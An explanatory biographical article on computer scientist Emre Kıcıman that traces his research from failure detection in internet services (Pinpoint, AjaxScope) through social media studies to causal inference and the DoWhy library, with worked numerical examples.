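# Emre Kıcıman: from systems research at Stanford to causal inference at Microsoft

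## Training at Stanford: detecting failures in internet services

Emre Kıcıman (also spelled Kiciman) is a computer scientist who has worked at Microsoft since finishing a PhD at Stanford University in 2005. According to his Microsoft profile page, he is Partner Research Manager and research head at Copilot Tuning, a service organisations use to adapt AI models to their own data. Much of his work concerns causal inference, the methods for estimating what an action or event changes. He and another researcher started DoWhy, an open-source library for making such estimates.

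At Stanford, Kıcıman studied how to detect failures in large internet services, and he kept working on the reliability of running services in his first years at Microsoft. By 2012 he was publishing on social media data, by 2015 on causes and effects in those data, and by 2023 on large language models. These dates come from his page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. The main source for his reasons for changing fields is an interview with his colleague Johannes Gehrke on Microsoft Research's podcast *What's Your Story*.

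### Correlation and causation

Two things are correlated when they tend to occur together. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. A confounder is a factor that influences both and can make them look causally linked when they are not.

In the interview, Kıcıman gives the example of a late-1990s study that found children in homes with night lights were more likely to become short-sighted. The researchers thought the lights were the cause, but they had not accounted for the parents' eyesight. Short-sighted parents were more likely to install night lights and also passed on a genetic tendency to short-sightedness.

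An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 60 of 100 children with short-sighted parents have a night light, as do 20 of 100 other children. Suppose also that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second become short-sighted, with or without a light. Then 26 of the 80 children with night lights become short-sighted (33%), compared with 24 of the 120 without (20%). The lights look harmful although they have no effect, and the difference disappears when one compares children within each group.

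An engineer looking for the broken part of a large website has a related problem, because one failing part often makes several others malfunction.

### From Berkeley to Stanford

Kıcıman earned his first degree, in electrical engineering and computer science, at the University of California, Berkeley. One summer he interned at Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, on a team of about 20 people preparing a version of the browser for IBM's OS/2 operating system. In the interview he dated the internship to around 1993, but later corrected the year to 1997. The next summer he was a research assistant at Berkeley with Randy Katz and Eric Brewer, working on mobile phone networks and the server infrastructure behind them. He said this experience led him to pursue a PhD. People in the laboratory were already trying out video calls over the internet, and he found the work more technically deep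 than his internship.

He went straight on to Stanford, where he received a master's degree in 2002 and a doctorate in 2005. His adviser was Armando Fox, a former student of Brewer's, according to the academic family tree Fox published in *Alumni*. Kıcıman's doctoral work was part of a joint project that Fox ran with David Patterson of Berkeley.

### Why repair time matters

The project was recovery-oriented computing, a Stanford and Berkeley research programme that treated failures as inevitable and aimed to detect and repair them quickly. The argument for it starts from a standard formula, which Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), used to make the case:

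availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure, or how long a system runs on average before it breaks, and MTTR is the mean time to recovery. Suppose a service runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to recover. Its availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0%. If engineers cut recovery to one hour, availability rises to 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%. To reach 99.9% by preventing failures instead, they would have to make the service run for 10,000 hours before it broke, ten times as long.

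Most earlier work had tried to increase the time to failure. Fox gave several reasons for working on recovery time. Operator error caused more than half of outages, and better hardware does not remove it. Recovery time is also easier to measure. Disk manufacturers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which few customers could check. Users may also prefer several short outages to a long one. In April 2002 the auction site eBay was largely down for 280 minutes, which made the news. Fox pointed out that a six-minute outage every week would have given about the same availability over a year, but probably would not have been reported.

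Recovery cannot start until someone notices the failure. One large site told the Stanford researchers that detection took about 75% of the time it spent recovering from application-level failures, and diagnosis another 18%. Kıcıman worked on detection.

Fast recovery also made a detector's false alarms less of a problem. Fox explains on his project page, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, that a detector with a fair number of false alarms can still improve availability if the unnecessary restarts cause little enough disruption.

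### How Pinpoint worked

Engineers at the time could monitor any site with simple checks, such as whether a server was still running or returning HTTP error codes, but these missed many faults that users could see, such as a shopping cart that silently failed to add an item. Tests of a site's intended functions could catch those faults, but engineers had to write them for each application and rewrite them whenever it changed.

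Pinpoint was the group's attempt to combine the advantages of both. Chen, Fratkin and colleagues, including Kıcıman, presented a first version in *Pinpoint* (2002). It tagged requests as they moved through a service, used a separate detector to identify which had failed, and then looked for components the failed requests had in common. The next version, presented in *Detecting and Localizing Anomalous Behavior to Discover Failures in Component-Based Internet Services* (Kıcıman and Fox, 2003), didn't need a separate detector. It learned what was usual and treated departures from it as possible failures. Kıcıman and Fox developed this work into a journal article in 2005.

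The first step is to record the path of every request, meaning the software components it passes through and their order. Kıcıman and Fox put the recording code into JBoss, an open-source server that runs Java applications, so they did not have to alter the applications. On their test machines, recording reduced the server's capacity from 35 requests a second to 29.

Next, Pinpoint models normal paths with a probabilistic context-free grammar, which linguists use to calculate how likely a sentence is. Here the "sentence" is a path, and each rule of the grammar gives the probability that one component calls certain others. *Path-Based Failure and Evolution Management* (Chen, Accardi and colleagues, 2004), which Kıcıman also co-wrote, gives an example of a grammar learned from only two requests. In one, A calls B and B calls C. In the other, A calls both B and C directly. In the resulting grammar,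 A calls only B half the time and both B and C half the time, while B calls C half the time and otherwise calls nothing. Multiplying the probabilities of the rules gives each observed path a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is split between two combinations that have not occurred yet. Allowing for new combinations reduces false alarms, but it can also make Pinpoint miss a faulty path.

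A request can be improbable without being suspicious. If a site has 100 equally common kinds of request, each has a probability of only 0.01. The 2003 version scores each step by how far its probability falls below the average of the alternatives at that point, then averages the scores along the path. If a component has two possible next steps, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the average is 0.5 and the rare step scores 0.48. If it has 100 equally likely next steps, each scores zero because its probability equals the average.

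Pinpoint also compares how often each component calls its neighbours with how often it normally does. It uses a chi-square test, a standard statistical check of whether observed proportions fit expected ones. Kıcıman and Fox explain the need for this with a faulty password checker that rejects everybody. Each refusal looks normal because some users mistype their passwords even when the checker works, so the fault can be detected only from the proportion of refusals.

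The last step is to find the component most closely associated with the odd paths. Imagine a small online shop in which the Inventory component normally passes each request on to a database. A fault makes it answer "out of stock" without asking the database. Six requests arrive:

| Request | Components on the path | Usual path? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Browse | Web, Catalogue | Yes |
| 2. Browse | Web, Catalogue | Yes |
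| 3. View cart | Web, Cart | Yes |
| 4. Check stock | Web, Catalogue, Inventory | No, the database is missing |
| 5. Buy | Web, Cart, Inventory | No, the database is missing |
| 6. Log in | Web, Accounts | Yes |

All six pages load without an error code, so a simple monitor raises no alarm. Pinpoint flags requests 4 and 5 and looks for the question that best separates them from the others. Every request uses Web, so asking about that component doesn't separate them. One of the two requests through Cart is flagged, as is one of the three through Catalogue. Both requests through Inventory are flagged, and no other requests are.

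Pinpoint makes this comparison with a decision tree. The algorithm picks the question that leaves the least entropy, which measures how mixed a group is. The six requests start with an entropy of 0.92 bits. Sorting them by whether they used Cart lowers the average to 0.87, and sorting them by whether they used Inventory lowers it to zero, so Pinpoint ranks Inventory as the most likely cause. The example resembles a real test in which Kıcıman and Fox broke the inventory component of a sample shop, and the only visible effect was that goods appeared to be out of stock.

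The result is still a correlation. Kıcıman and Fox assumed that at least some of the listed components had caused the failure, and they noted that the tree cannot distinguish between two components that always appear together. Pinpoint also did not find the underlying bug, but knowing which component to restart is often enough for quick recovery.

The method also needs heavy traffic and a service that works properly most of the time. Pinpoint compares a component with its own past and with identical copies on other machines, so it treats a fault as normal if the fault has always been there and affects all the copies.

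### Tests with injected faults

The researchers tested Pinpoint using fault injection: they deliberately broke a system and checked whether Pinpoint detected the failure and found its cause. Because they had introduced the fault themselves, they knew what the correct diagnosis was.

They used two versions of Petstore, a sample online shop from Sun Microsystems, and RUBiS, an imitation of eBay from Rice University. They inserted three kinds of fault into one component after another: an error that the program should expect and handle, an unexpected error such as a division by zero, and an omitted call, where the component did nothing when called. In the 2004 paper, they did this to 24 components of the two Petstores. They trained Pinpoint on five minutes of fault-free traffic and then ran each broken version for five minutes.

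Pinpoint's path analysis missed 10% of the faults in that study, and monitoring of HTTP errors missed 17%. HTTP monitoring did better on omitted calls, missing 13% against Pinpoint's 17%. However, it mostly caught later consequences of a fault rather than the requests the fault hit directly, which makes the source harder to trace. In one of the 2003 tests, a fault during account creation caused the shop to lose track of a customer, who then had to sign in again at the last stage of a purchase. The sign-in page had no error code, but its path was very unusual for that kind of request.

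The journal article, *Detecting Application-Level Failures in Component-based Internet Services* (2005), gives more favourable figures. Kıcıman and Fox report that Pinpoint detected 89–96% of major failures, compared with 20–70% for existing techniques that also needed no knowledge of the application. Pinpoint's detection rate is around 90% in both papers, but its lead over simpler tools varies much more and seems to depend on which tools and faults one counts.

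In the 2003 draft, the false alarm rate was 1–2% at a setting that caught more than 80% of failed requests. Catching that share was enough to find most faults, since a fault usually affects many requests and can be detected from a few of them. By comparison, a monitor that searched the server logs for the word "exception" reported a failure in every control run, when nothing was wrong.

The experiments measured how often Pinpoint detected a narrow set of faults chosen by the experimenters, not how often it would detect real outages. *Recovery Oriented Computing*, a joint project report by Patterson, Brown and colleagues, including Kıcıman, found that operator error was the leading cause of outages at internet sites. None of the three injected faults imitated an operator's mistake or made an application crash or hang. According to the 2004 paper, Pinpoint would probably also do worse after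 a software upgrade that changes normal behaviour, or when a bug corrupts data without changing the path of a request.

Later researchers have had the same difficulty. Fault injection is now common at companies such as Netflix, Google and Amazon, but according to *FastFI* (2026) it is still hard to anticipate which faults are critical to test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) draws faults at random from 31 types and discards those users would not notice, because many injected faults do no visible harm.

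The Stanford and Berkeley group had some evidence from real failures. Chen and colleagues used ten records of failures at eBay, with 14 known causes among machines, software and databases. The decision tree identified 13 of the 14 causes (93%), with 23% false positives. This is better than the evidence from the sample shops, though the number of cases is small. It also concerns only diagnosis, because the researchers already knew that these failures had happened. The records therefore cannot show how many other failures Pinpoint would have missed.

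### The thesis and the claim to be first

The first half of Kıcıman's thesis, *Using Statistical Monitoring to Detect Failures in Internet Services*, covers detection and includes what the abstract calls "encouraging early results" from two large real services. In the interview he says he worked with two companies, Amazon and one he does not name. The second half covers how to find the cause of a failure and how to work out undocumented rules in the Windows Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Fox lists the thesis among the projects that inspired the RAD Lab, a later research laboratory at Berkeley.

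Kıcıman traces the phrase "statistical monitoring" to limits that Fox and Patterson set on the wording of his thesis. He recalls that they would not let him write "artificial intelligence" anywhere in it, because the field was out of favour and they feared he would not get a job. They allowed "machine learning" in the text but not in the title. The documents do not confirm the motive, but their wording is consistent with his account. The abstract defines statistical monitoring as the use of statistical analysis and machine learning on live observations of a system. *Statistical Monitoring + Predictable Recovery = Self-** (2004), by Fox, Kıcıman, Patterson and others, openly uses the term "statistical machine learning", and the 2005 article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*.

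He also says in the interview that this was the first work to apply machine learning to detecting and diagnosing faults in large-scale systems, which is probably too strong. Ward, Glynn and Richardson had already tested statistical models on real failures in *Internet Service Performance Failure Detection* (1998), using measurements from company proxy servers, but they were looking for poor network performance, not broken application functions. The 2004 paper makes a narrower claim. It cites other systems that traced requests or analysed them statistically, mostly to find out why a service was slow, and claims novelty for using paths to check whether a service was working correctly. The same kind of grammar had been proposed for one of those systems, Magpie, but not applied to finding anomalies. On this evidence Pinpoint was early, and perhaps first in its particular use of request paths.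 Kıcıman's profile page describes it more cautiously as "some of the first work" of its kind.

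## Early years at Microsoft: from running services to social media

When Kıcıman left Stanford, few employers could use his speciality. He said in the Microsoft Research interview that universities had no large internet services and that most companies that ran them had no research arm. Microsoft had both, so he joined its research division straight after his PhD.

He continued to work on reliability. Pinpoint had monitored the components inside a service. He now assumed that those were working and studied what else could stop a user from getting a page, including the network and the user's own browser. His publications on network problems listed on dblp include a 2006 paper on using web logs to trace distant connection problems, written with David Maltz, John Platt and Moisés Goldszmidt, and a 2007 paper with Platt and Maltz on fast statistical methods for diagnosing internet faults.

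### AjaxScope: measuring code in users' browsers

In the mid-2000s, sites such as Google Maps and Yahoo! Mail began to do much of their work in the browser, using programs written in JavaScript. Developers could not see what happened to those programs after they left the server. In *AjaxScope*, Kıcıman and Livshits (2007) found that Microsoft's map site sent each visitor about 64,000 lines of code. They also found that browsers ran the same code at very different speeds. Joining pieces of text with a plus sign 10,000 times took 4.8 seconds in Internet Explorer 6 and 6 milliseconds in Opera 9.1.

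A website sends its code again each time someone opens a page, so developers can send different versions to different people. Kıcıman and Benjamin Livshits, a colleague at Microsoft Research, used this in AjaxScope, a proxy program that sits between a website and its users. It intercepts the outgoing JavaScript, breaks it down into statements and expressions, inserts code to take measurements, and sends the result on. The inserted code stores its observations in the browser's memory and regularly reports them to the proxy, which combines the reports from all users. The original website and the browser need no changes.

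AjaxScope has a simple use in finding loops that never end. For example, a script that adds a picture to a page for every picture already on it will never finish, because each new picture makes the list longer. AjaxScope puts a counter in every loop and warns the developer if the count passes a chosen limit.

Recording a single message took only 0.01–0.02 milliseconds, but timing every function in a large program added up. AjaxScope therefore measured programs in rounds. It began by timing only whole blocks of script and the code that responds to events such as mouse clicks. If the measurements showed that a block was slow, later users received a version that also timed the functions inside it. This continued until AjaxScope had traced the delay to particular functions that took more than 5 milliseconds.

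Kıcıman and Livshits tried this on 90 sites. They picked 12 by hand, including Google Maps, Microsoft's map site, Yahoo, CNN, the BBC and two online games. The other 78 came from a sample of pages that people had clicked in MSN search results.

| Cost of timing a site | Timing every function | Timing in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Places measured (median) | 89 | 3 |
| Data sent back (median) | 92 KB | 4 KB |
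| Data sent back (mean) | 300 KB | 64 KB |

The saving in processing time was smaller, with a mean reduction of 20% and a median of 30%.

AjaxScope's check for memory leaks was too slow to run in full for any one user. In many browsers of the time, a script object and a page element that referred to each other could stay in memory after they were no longer needed. AjaxScope found such pairs by looking for a circular chain of references each time the program stored a value in an object. On CNN's home page this meant 1,600 checks, which raised the start-up time from 0.23 to 1.8 seconds. AjaxScope could instead give each visitor a random selection of the checks, which reduced the delay in proportion.

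The published figures allow a rough calculation of how well this works. If each visitor receives 10% of the checks, start-up takes about 0.23 + 0.1 × (1.8 − 0.23) = 0.39 seconds. The probability that 100 visitors all miss a particular check is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Across 1,600 checks, the expected number missed is 0.04, so 100 visitors would almost certainly cover every check between them, provided they all ran the same parts of the program.

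The leak checker found possible leaks in the start-up code of four of the 12 hand-picked sites, including CNN and Yahoo. These flaws were already present in working websites, whereas most of the evidence for Pinpoint came from faults that the researchers had inserted. The experiments used one client computer and one proxy, without a crowd of real users. They measured the overhead of each user's share of the work but did not test the system at its intended scale. The prototype also took about 600 milliseconds to parse 10,000 lines of code, and it disabled the browser's caching of scripts, which normally speeds up repeat visits.

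AjaxScope could also run A/B tests, in which some users receive the original code and others a changed version. Kıcıman and Livshits used one to look for functions on the map site whose results the browser could store and reuse. Of 1,927 functions, 29 always seemed to give the same answer for the same input. Storing the results was safe for two of these and made them 21% and 100% faster, although each saved less than 0.2 milliseconds per call. Three slower functions also looked safe but probably were not. One returned the height of the browser window, which had stayed the same during the test but would change if a user resized the window. A developer had to know what the function was for to see the problem.

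Microsoft released a public version, called Ajax View, for academic and other non-commercial use. In the interview Kıcıman said he had built the system to collect data that he could analyse a couple of years later. By then his work was moving towards search. His manager, Yi-Min Wang, had joined Harry Shum in setting up the Internet Services Research Center to help Microsoft's search engine.

### U Rank and the interrupted talks

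Shuo Chen, another Microsoft researcher, had built a tool that let people give the search team feedback by dragging search results into the order they wanted. Kıcıman wanted to rearrange results and share them with friends. He asked Chen to build this, but Chen was too busy, so Kıcıman spent six months doing it himself.

Microsoft opened the resulting system, U Rank, to users in the United States in October 2008. They could reorder or delete search results, write notes under them, add pictures and videos, and move a result from one search to another. In a description reproduced in Battelle Media's *Microsoft's U Rank* (2008), Microsoft suggested keeping lists of hotels for a trip or recommending restaurants to friends. Friends could see a user's edits, but the edits did not affect anyone else's results.

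Kıcıman recalls that perhaps 10,000 people outside Microsoft tried it, and that every extra click an action needed cut its use by about a factor of ten. Many people starred a result to bring it to the top. Fewer dragged results around a page, and almost nobody dragged one from one search to another. Some users were afraid they would spoil the results for everyone else. He was recalling all this more than 15 years later, so the tenfold figure is best read as a rough impression.

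U Rank never became part of Microsoft's main search engine. He said that adding it would have required the company to keep track of users and retrieve each person's past edits within 100 milliseconds, and that it lacked the infrastructure. *Microsoft Search Engine Personalizes Results*, a 2008 news story, supports the point about speed. It quotes the blogger Frederic Lardinois, who found that results took a long time to load and that dragging them sometimes worked badly.

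Kıcıman also remembers a headline that described Google as quickly following Microsoft with a similar feature. Google launched SearchWiki, its own tool for editing results, in November 2008. But The Next Web's *Biggest Update to Google, ever!* (2008) reported that some users had been testing it for several months, so Google had probably started work on it before U Rank appeared.

The reaction to his talks about U Rank changed his research. During a demonstration, someone in the audience noticed a message on the screen that Mike had edited a search page, and asked Kıcıman to click on it to see what Mike had done. Similar questions, unrelated to the talk, interrupted him several times, and he began to wonder what else one could do with data that people found so interesting. More broadly, he says he made the move because systems work often felt hidden in the background and he wanted to be closer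 to problems that mattered to people.

His publications suggest a slower change than the story about Mike does. Around 2008 he interviewed developers and operations staff across Microsoft for a long report on the reliability of its services. In 2010 he was still publishing on tools for building internet services, and he co-edited the proceedings of a conference on self-managing computer systems that year.

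Sharing searches raised a privacy problem, which he worked on with Chen and two others. Danezis, Aura and colleagues (2010), in *How to share your favourite search results while preserving privacy and quality*, noted that U Rank passed edits to a user's direct friends without further privacy protection. They proposed passing a recommendation to a group chosen so that about ten people could each have been its source. The group's members would have many links to one another. In a group of ten, for example, each member might have to be friends with at least seven of the others, which would make it hard for a spammer to get in. The scheme would also have hidden who made an edit, which his audiences had wanted to know.

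In 2009 he and Chun-Kai Wang, a software engineer at Microsoft Research, released his next prototype, a browser toolbar that drew a box around words on ordinary web pages if one of the user's friends had posted something related. Chang describes how hard the matching was in *Integrating Browser, Social Networks*. The software had to decide whether "i luv cars" referred to vehicles or to the Pixar film, with almost no surrounding text. Messages on Facebook and Twitter also differed in style, and the vocabulary kept changing. Kıcıman later co-wrote several papers on identifying the people and things that short messages mention.

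### Tweets about weather and violence

By 2012 he was using social media to study people's behaviour, a field called computational social science. He presented two studies that year at ICWSM, then called the International AAAI Conference on Weblogs and Social Media. AAAI is the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

In *OMG, I Have to Tweet that!* (2012), which he wrote alone, Kıcıman studied a basic weakness of such data. People choose what to report, so if tweets about flu double, more people may be ill, or those who are ill may be more inclined to mention it. He compared a year of tweets about the weather with independent weather records. As with an injected fault, he knew what had really happened and could examine how the tweets differed from it.

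For each weather event, he calculated how extreme it was, how expected it was and how big a change it was. He then tested how well these factors, together with basic weather information, explained the daily rise and fall in tweets. A single model for all places accounted for over 40% of the variability, while separate models for each metropolitan area accounted for 70% on average.

A count of tweets is therefore a distorted measure of events, but some of the distortion is predictable. A later study of weather tweets, described in UCAR's *Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate*, also found that expectations matter, because people soon began to treat unusual temperatures as normal. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond weather, because people may well keep quiet about an illness or a crime, which they have little reason to do about snow.

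The other study, *Narcotweets* (Monroy-Hernández, Kiciman and colleagues, 2012), examined how people in four Mexican cities used Twitter during the country's drug war. The other two researchers were danah boyd and Scott Counts, also of Microsoft Research. Drug cartels had threatened journalists, so silence could be a matter of safety, and the leading newspaper in Saltillo had admitted in an editorial that it sometimes left information out. Residents used hashtags such as #mtyfollow, for Monterrey, to warn each other about shootings.

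Microsoft's contract with Twitter gave the researchers access to every public post. They collected 596,591 tweets with the four cities' hashtags from August 2010 to November 2011. About half (49.5%) contained new material, 30.7% repeated other people's messages, and the rest mentioned or replied to someone. A few people did much of the posting. In Monterrey, 52.8% of users tweeted only once, while nine people tweeted more than a thousand times each. Four of the ten most active accounts there had unusually large numbers of both followers and mentions. All four received reports from others and passed them on, a role the researchers called curator.

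The study also followed a false rumour in Veracruz. At 11:56 on 25 August 2011, a user reported that armed men had kidnapped five children from a school. Twelve people repeated the message, including a curator with more than 5,000 followers. The state governor denied it on Twitter four minutes later, but dozens of parents rushed to collect their children, and panic and traffic jams spread through the city. Police arrested two people on terrorism charges. After protests, the state released them but also passed a law against spreading false information that might cause panic.

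This kind of descriptive study can establish what people posted, how unevenly they took part and the order of events. It is weaker evidence about the population. Monroy-Hernández and colleagues estimated that 1.48% of the cities' residents had tweeted about the violence, but they had to assume that everyone who used a city's hashtag lived there and had only one account. They also missed anyone who wrote about the violence without using the hashtags.

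The counts also cannot establish causes. The researchers argued that social media filled a gap left by frightened newspapers and local governments. This is plausible, and the Saltillo editorial supports part of it. But violence may be a confounder, since a wave of it could both silence newspapers and give people more to tweet about. Tweets might then rise as news coverage fell, even if the loss of coverage had no effect on Twitter use. In Veracruz, some parents may have heard the rumour by telephone or from neighbours, so the timing alone does not show how much of the panic Twitter caused. AjaxScope would have let Kıcıman give two groups of users different versions of a program and compare them, but he could not run a similar experiment on press coverage in different cities.

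*The New War Correspondents* (2013), a follow-up by the same four researchers and Munmun De Choudhury, added "conversational techniques" to the counts and observation. Talking to people can reveal why they say they post, but not what they would have done in other circumstances.

### ICWSM and the symposium on observational studies

ICWSM became one of the main places where Kıcıman published, including later papers that tried to estimate effects. AAAI's archive lists him as general chair of the 2013 conference, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 8 to 11 July. A general chair oversees the whole conference, including its organising team, budget and schedule, while the programme chairs run the reviewing and select the papers. According to dblp, he edited the proceedings with Nicole Ellison, Bernie Hogan, Paul Resnick and Ian Soboroff.

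He also organised an AAAI Spring Symposium on observational studies with De Choudhury and Elad Yom-Tov, a Microsoft colleague. He co-wrote the report on the 2016 symposium series in *AI Magazine*. An observational study analyses what happened without assigning anyone to a treatment. Most social media research is observational, since the people in the data decide for themselves what to do and post.

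## Causal inference: studies of social media and the DoWhy library

Kıcıman traces his interest in causal inference to one day at a conference. In the Microsoft Research interview, he recalled that almost every speaker described a fascinating finding from social data, such as how people make friends or how a disease spreads, and then ended by warning that correlation is not causation. He felt the speakers were taking back what the audience had just learned. He had heard that researchers could, under certain conditions, learn about causes without running an experiment, and he decided that day to find out how. He did not name the conference or the year.

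Kıcıman said that his first causal work was a collaboration with Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech on mental health and suicidal thoughts. The publication record supports this, although he was already working close to the subject. In *Towards Decision Support and Goal Achievement*, Kıcıman and Richardson (2015) tried to learn from Twitter what tends to follow from everyday actions. They compared the tweets of people who had just got a cat with those of other users, and listed pros and cons for anyone considering one. They also found that marathon runners who tweeted about long training runs were more likely to report a personal record. This is only a correlation, because dedicated runners may both train more and be faster for other reasons. Kıcıman and Richardson said they were not attempting causal reasoning. They mentioned one causal method, propensity score matching, but doubted that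 social media data would meet its assumptions.

### Propensity scores

In an experiment, researchers assign a treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average. In an observational study, they have to look for similar treated and untreated people afterward, which is difficult when people differ in thousands of ways. A propensity score reduces those differences to one number, the estimated probability that a person receives the treatment given their other traits. Researchers group people with similar scores into strata, compare treated and untreated people within each stratum, and average the results.

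Suppose a university offers tutoring after a midterm exam and 1,000 students go on to take the final. The numbers here are invented.

| Midterm result | Tutored students who passed the final | Other students who passed the final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (400 students) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +20 points |
| Passed (600 students) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | +10 points |
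| Everyone | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 440 of 600 (73.3%) | −5.8 points |

Tutoring seems to lower the overall pass rate because most of the students who took it were already struggling. The propensity score is 0.75 for students who failed the midterm and 0.17 for those who passed. Within each group, tutored students did better. Weighting the two differences by group size gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 points in favour of tutoring.

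A propensity score is unnecessary with only one confounder but useful with thousands, as in social media data, where every word a person has used can count as a trait. It corrects only for traits that appear in the data. If the tutored students were also more motivated, some of the 14 points would be due to motivation.

### Reddit comments and suicidal thoughts

*Discovering Shifts to Suicidal Ideation from Mental Health Content in Social Media* (De Choudhury, Kıcıman and colleagues, 2016) presented a statistical method for inferring which people might move from discussing mental health to expressing suicidal thoughts. *The Language of Social Support in Social Media* (De Choudhury and Kıcıman, 2017) used the same Reddit data to examine whether the comments people received affected that risk. It won a Best Paper Award at ICWSM.

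The data covered 14 mental health forums and SuicideWatch, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts, from February to November 2014. De Choudhury and Kıcıman found 440 people who posted only on the mental health forums for the first six months and then posted on SuicideWatch in the next three. For comparison, they drew another 440 at random from the 28,831 people who had never posted there. The two groups had received about 104,000 comments.

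Each "treatment" was a word or two-word phrase in a comment. For the phrase "stay strong", for example, the treated group was everyone who had received a comment containing it. To adjust for differences between people, De Choudhury and Kıcıman calculated propensity scores from all the words in each person's earlier posts and in the comments they had already received. They then divided people into ten strata by score and compared how many treated and untreated people in each stratum later posted on SuicideWatch. They repeated this for 11,278 words and phrases.

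They also had two specialists check whether the method was comparing similar people. The specialists read pairs of posts, one by a treated user and one by an untreated user, and judged whether they showed similar signs of risk. In the three lowest strata, the posts often did not. One pair combined a post about depression with a post about a microphone's sound quality. De Choudhury and Kıcıman dropped those strata, so each final estimate they list covers only 20–60% of the users.

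People who received a comment containing the phrase "am sorry" were later 53 percentage points more likely to post on SuicideWatch than comparable people who did not. The increase was 52 points for "stay strong" and 31 for "proud". "Gently" was associated with a decrease of 31 points, and "fight the", as in "fight the stigma", with a decrease of 23.

The evidence for the protective phrases is weak. A z-score measures how large a result is relative to chance variation, and researchers usually look for a value beyond 1.96 in either direction. Only two of the 20 protective phrases listed, "gently" and "sure of", reach that threshold. If none of the 11,278 phrases had any effect, about 280 would pass it on the protective side by chance. The 20 phrases linked to higher risk have z-scores of about 4 or more, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such score on average.

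Confounding might still explain the harmful phrases, even though chance does not. People write "am sorry" or "stay strong" to someone who seems to be in serious trouble, and that person may already be more likely to turn to SuicideWatch. The adjustment accounted for the words a person had used before, but those words may not capture how desperate a post sounded.

De Choudhury and Kıcıman also sorted 200 comments by the kind of support they offered. Among comments with protective phrases, 31% offered esteem, such as praise or encouragement, and 23% a sense of belonging. Among those with harmful phrases, 40% simply acknowledged the person's feelings and 23% gave information. They report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test statistic they print (5.92 with five degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.3. The statistic is probably a misprint, since the percentages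 differ so much. A bigger problem is that they chose the comments for containing these phrases, and a comment with the word "depressed" is likely to acknowledge someone's feelings.

The size of the effects also depends on how the researchers built the sample, in which half the people went on to post on SuicideWatch. Among all eligible users the share was about 1.5%, so an increase of 50 percentage points does not apply to an ordinary Reddit user. The study also measured posts rather than suicidal thoughts themselves. Some people have such thoughts and never write about them, and a kind comment might encourage someone to ask for help on SuicideWatch, which would count as harm in this study.

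De Choudhury and Kıcıman acknowledged that their data did not meet the assumptions needed to establish causes, and named psychological traits and events outside Reddit as likely hidden confounders. They still suggested tools to help moderators discourage harmful phrases and promote protective ones, which goes further than the evidence. If "stay strong" is only a sign that a commenter is worried, discouraging it would take away support without lowering anyone's risk. The researchers also asked what moderators would owe a person whom such a tool identified as at risk, and whether it would restrict well-meaning people's speech.

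### Drinking in the first term of college

*Using Longitudinal Social Media Analysis* (Kıcıman, Counts and Gasser, 2018) applied propensity scores to a much larger group. The researchers identified 63,387 Twitter users who probably started college in 2010 and collected their 659 million tweets up to May 2015. About 21,000 of these students had mentioned alcohol on at least 5% of the days they tweeted in autumn 2010. The researchers compared them with a similar number who had not mentioned it at all, adjusting for how often the students had tweeted and which words they had used in the six weeks beforehand.

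For almost two years, the alcohol group was about 10% less likely to mention studying, except in the summers. It used about 10% more words related to crime and the police for nearly all of college.

Some evidence supports this kind of adjustment. Kıcıman and colleagues cite a study by Eckles and Bakshy in which adjusting for many traits removed 97% of the bias, as measured against a randomised experiment. In the college data, the adjustment reduced the largest difference between the groups on any of 49,000 measures from 1.0 to 0.21 standard deviations, within the customary limit of 0.25.

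But the later tweets suggest that the study may have missed something. The topics that differed most were "worship" and "divine", which the students who had not mentioned alcohol used far more. A religious upbringing could keep a student away from both alcohol and the police, and six weeks of tweets may not reveal that upbringing. Kıcıman and colleagues pointed out that their results would also include the effects of anything else that happened during the autumn term.

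The students were not representative either. The researchers dropped the half who tweeted least, and people who stopped using Twitter disappeared from the data. Mentioning alcohol is also different from drinking it, although earlier studies had found that the two were correlated.

All the tweets were public. The researchers analysed them anonymously, reported only combined results and reworded the examples so that nobody could search for the people who wrote them. These steps protect people's identities but don't replace consent. A student who tweeted about a beer in 2010 could hardly have expected to become part of a five-year study of drinking.

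Kıcıman also returned to the question he had studied with Richardson. In *Distilling the Outcomes of Personal Experiences* (2017), Olteanu, Varol and Kıcıman used propensity scores to study what happens after many kinds of experience. *Answering What If, Should I and Other Expectation Exploration Queries*, by Kıcıman and Thelin, proposed using causal inference to answer the questions people ask search engines before making a decision.

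### DoWhy

Kıcıman works closely on causal methods with Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research India. They published a tutorial on causal inference in 2018 and drew on it for DoWhy, their open-source Python library. Sharma and Kiciman (2020) explain in *DoWhy* that most existing libraries only calculated the size of an effect, leaving analysts to work out which assumptions the calculation needed and whether it could be trusted. DoWhy divides the work into four steps, which the tutoring example can illustrate.

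The first step is to model the problem by drawing a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables are assumed to influence which others. Here, one arrow runs from the midterm result to tutoring, because students who failed are more likely to sign up. Another runs from the midterm result to the final, and a third from tutoring to the final. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable has no direct influence on the other. If the analyst draws only part of the graph, DoWhy treats the remaining variables as possible confounders.

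The second step is to identify the effect, which means using the graph to work out whether the data can answer the question and by what calculation. Here DoWhy would find that comparing students with the same midterm result is enough. If the midterm results were missing, it could look for another method, such as using an instrumental variable, which changes who receives the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way. A lottery for tutoring places is one example.

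The third step is to estimate the effect with a statistical method. Stratifying by propensity score would give the 14 points calculated earlier. DoWhy offers several other methods and can use those in the EconML and CausalML libraries.

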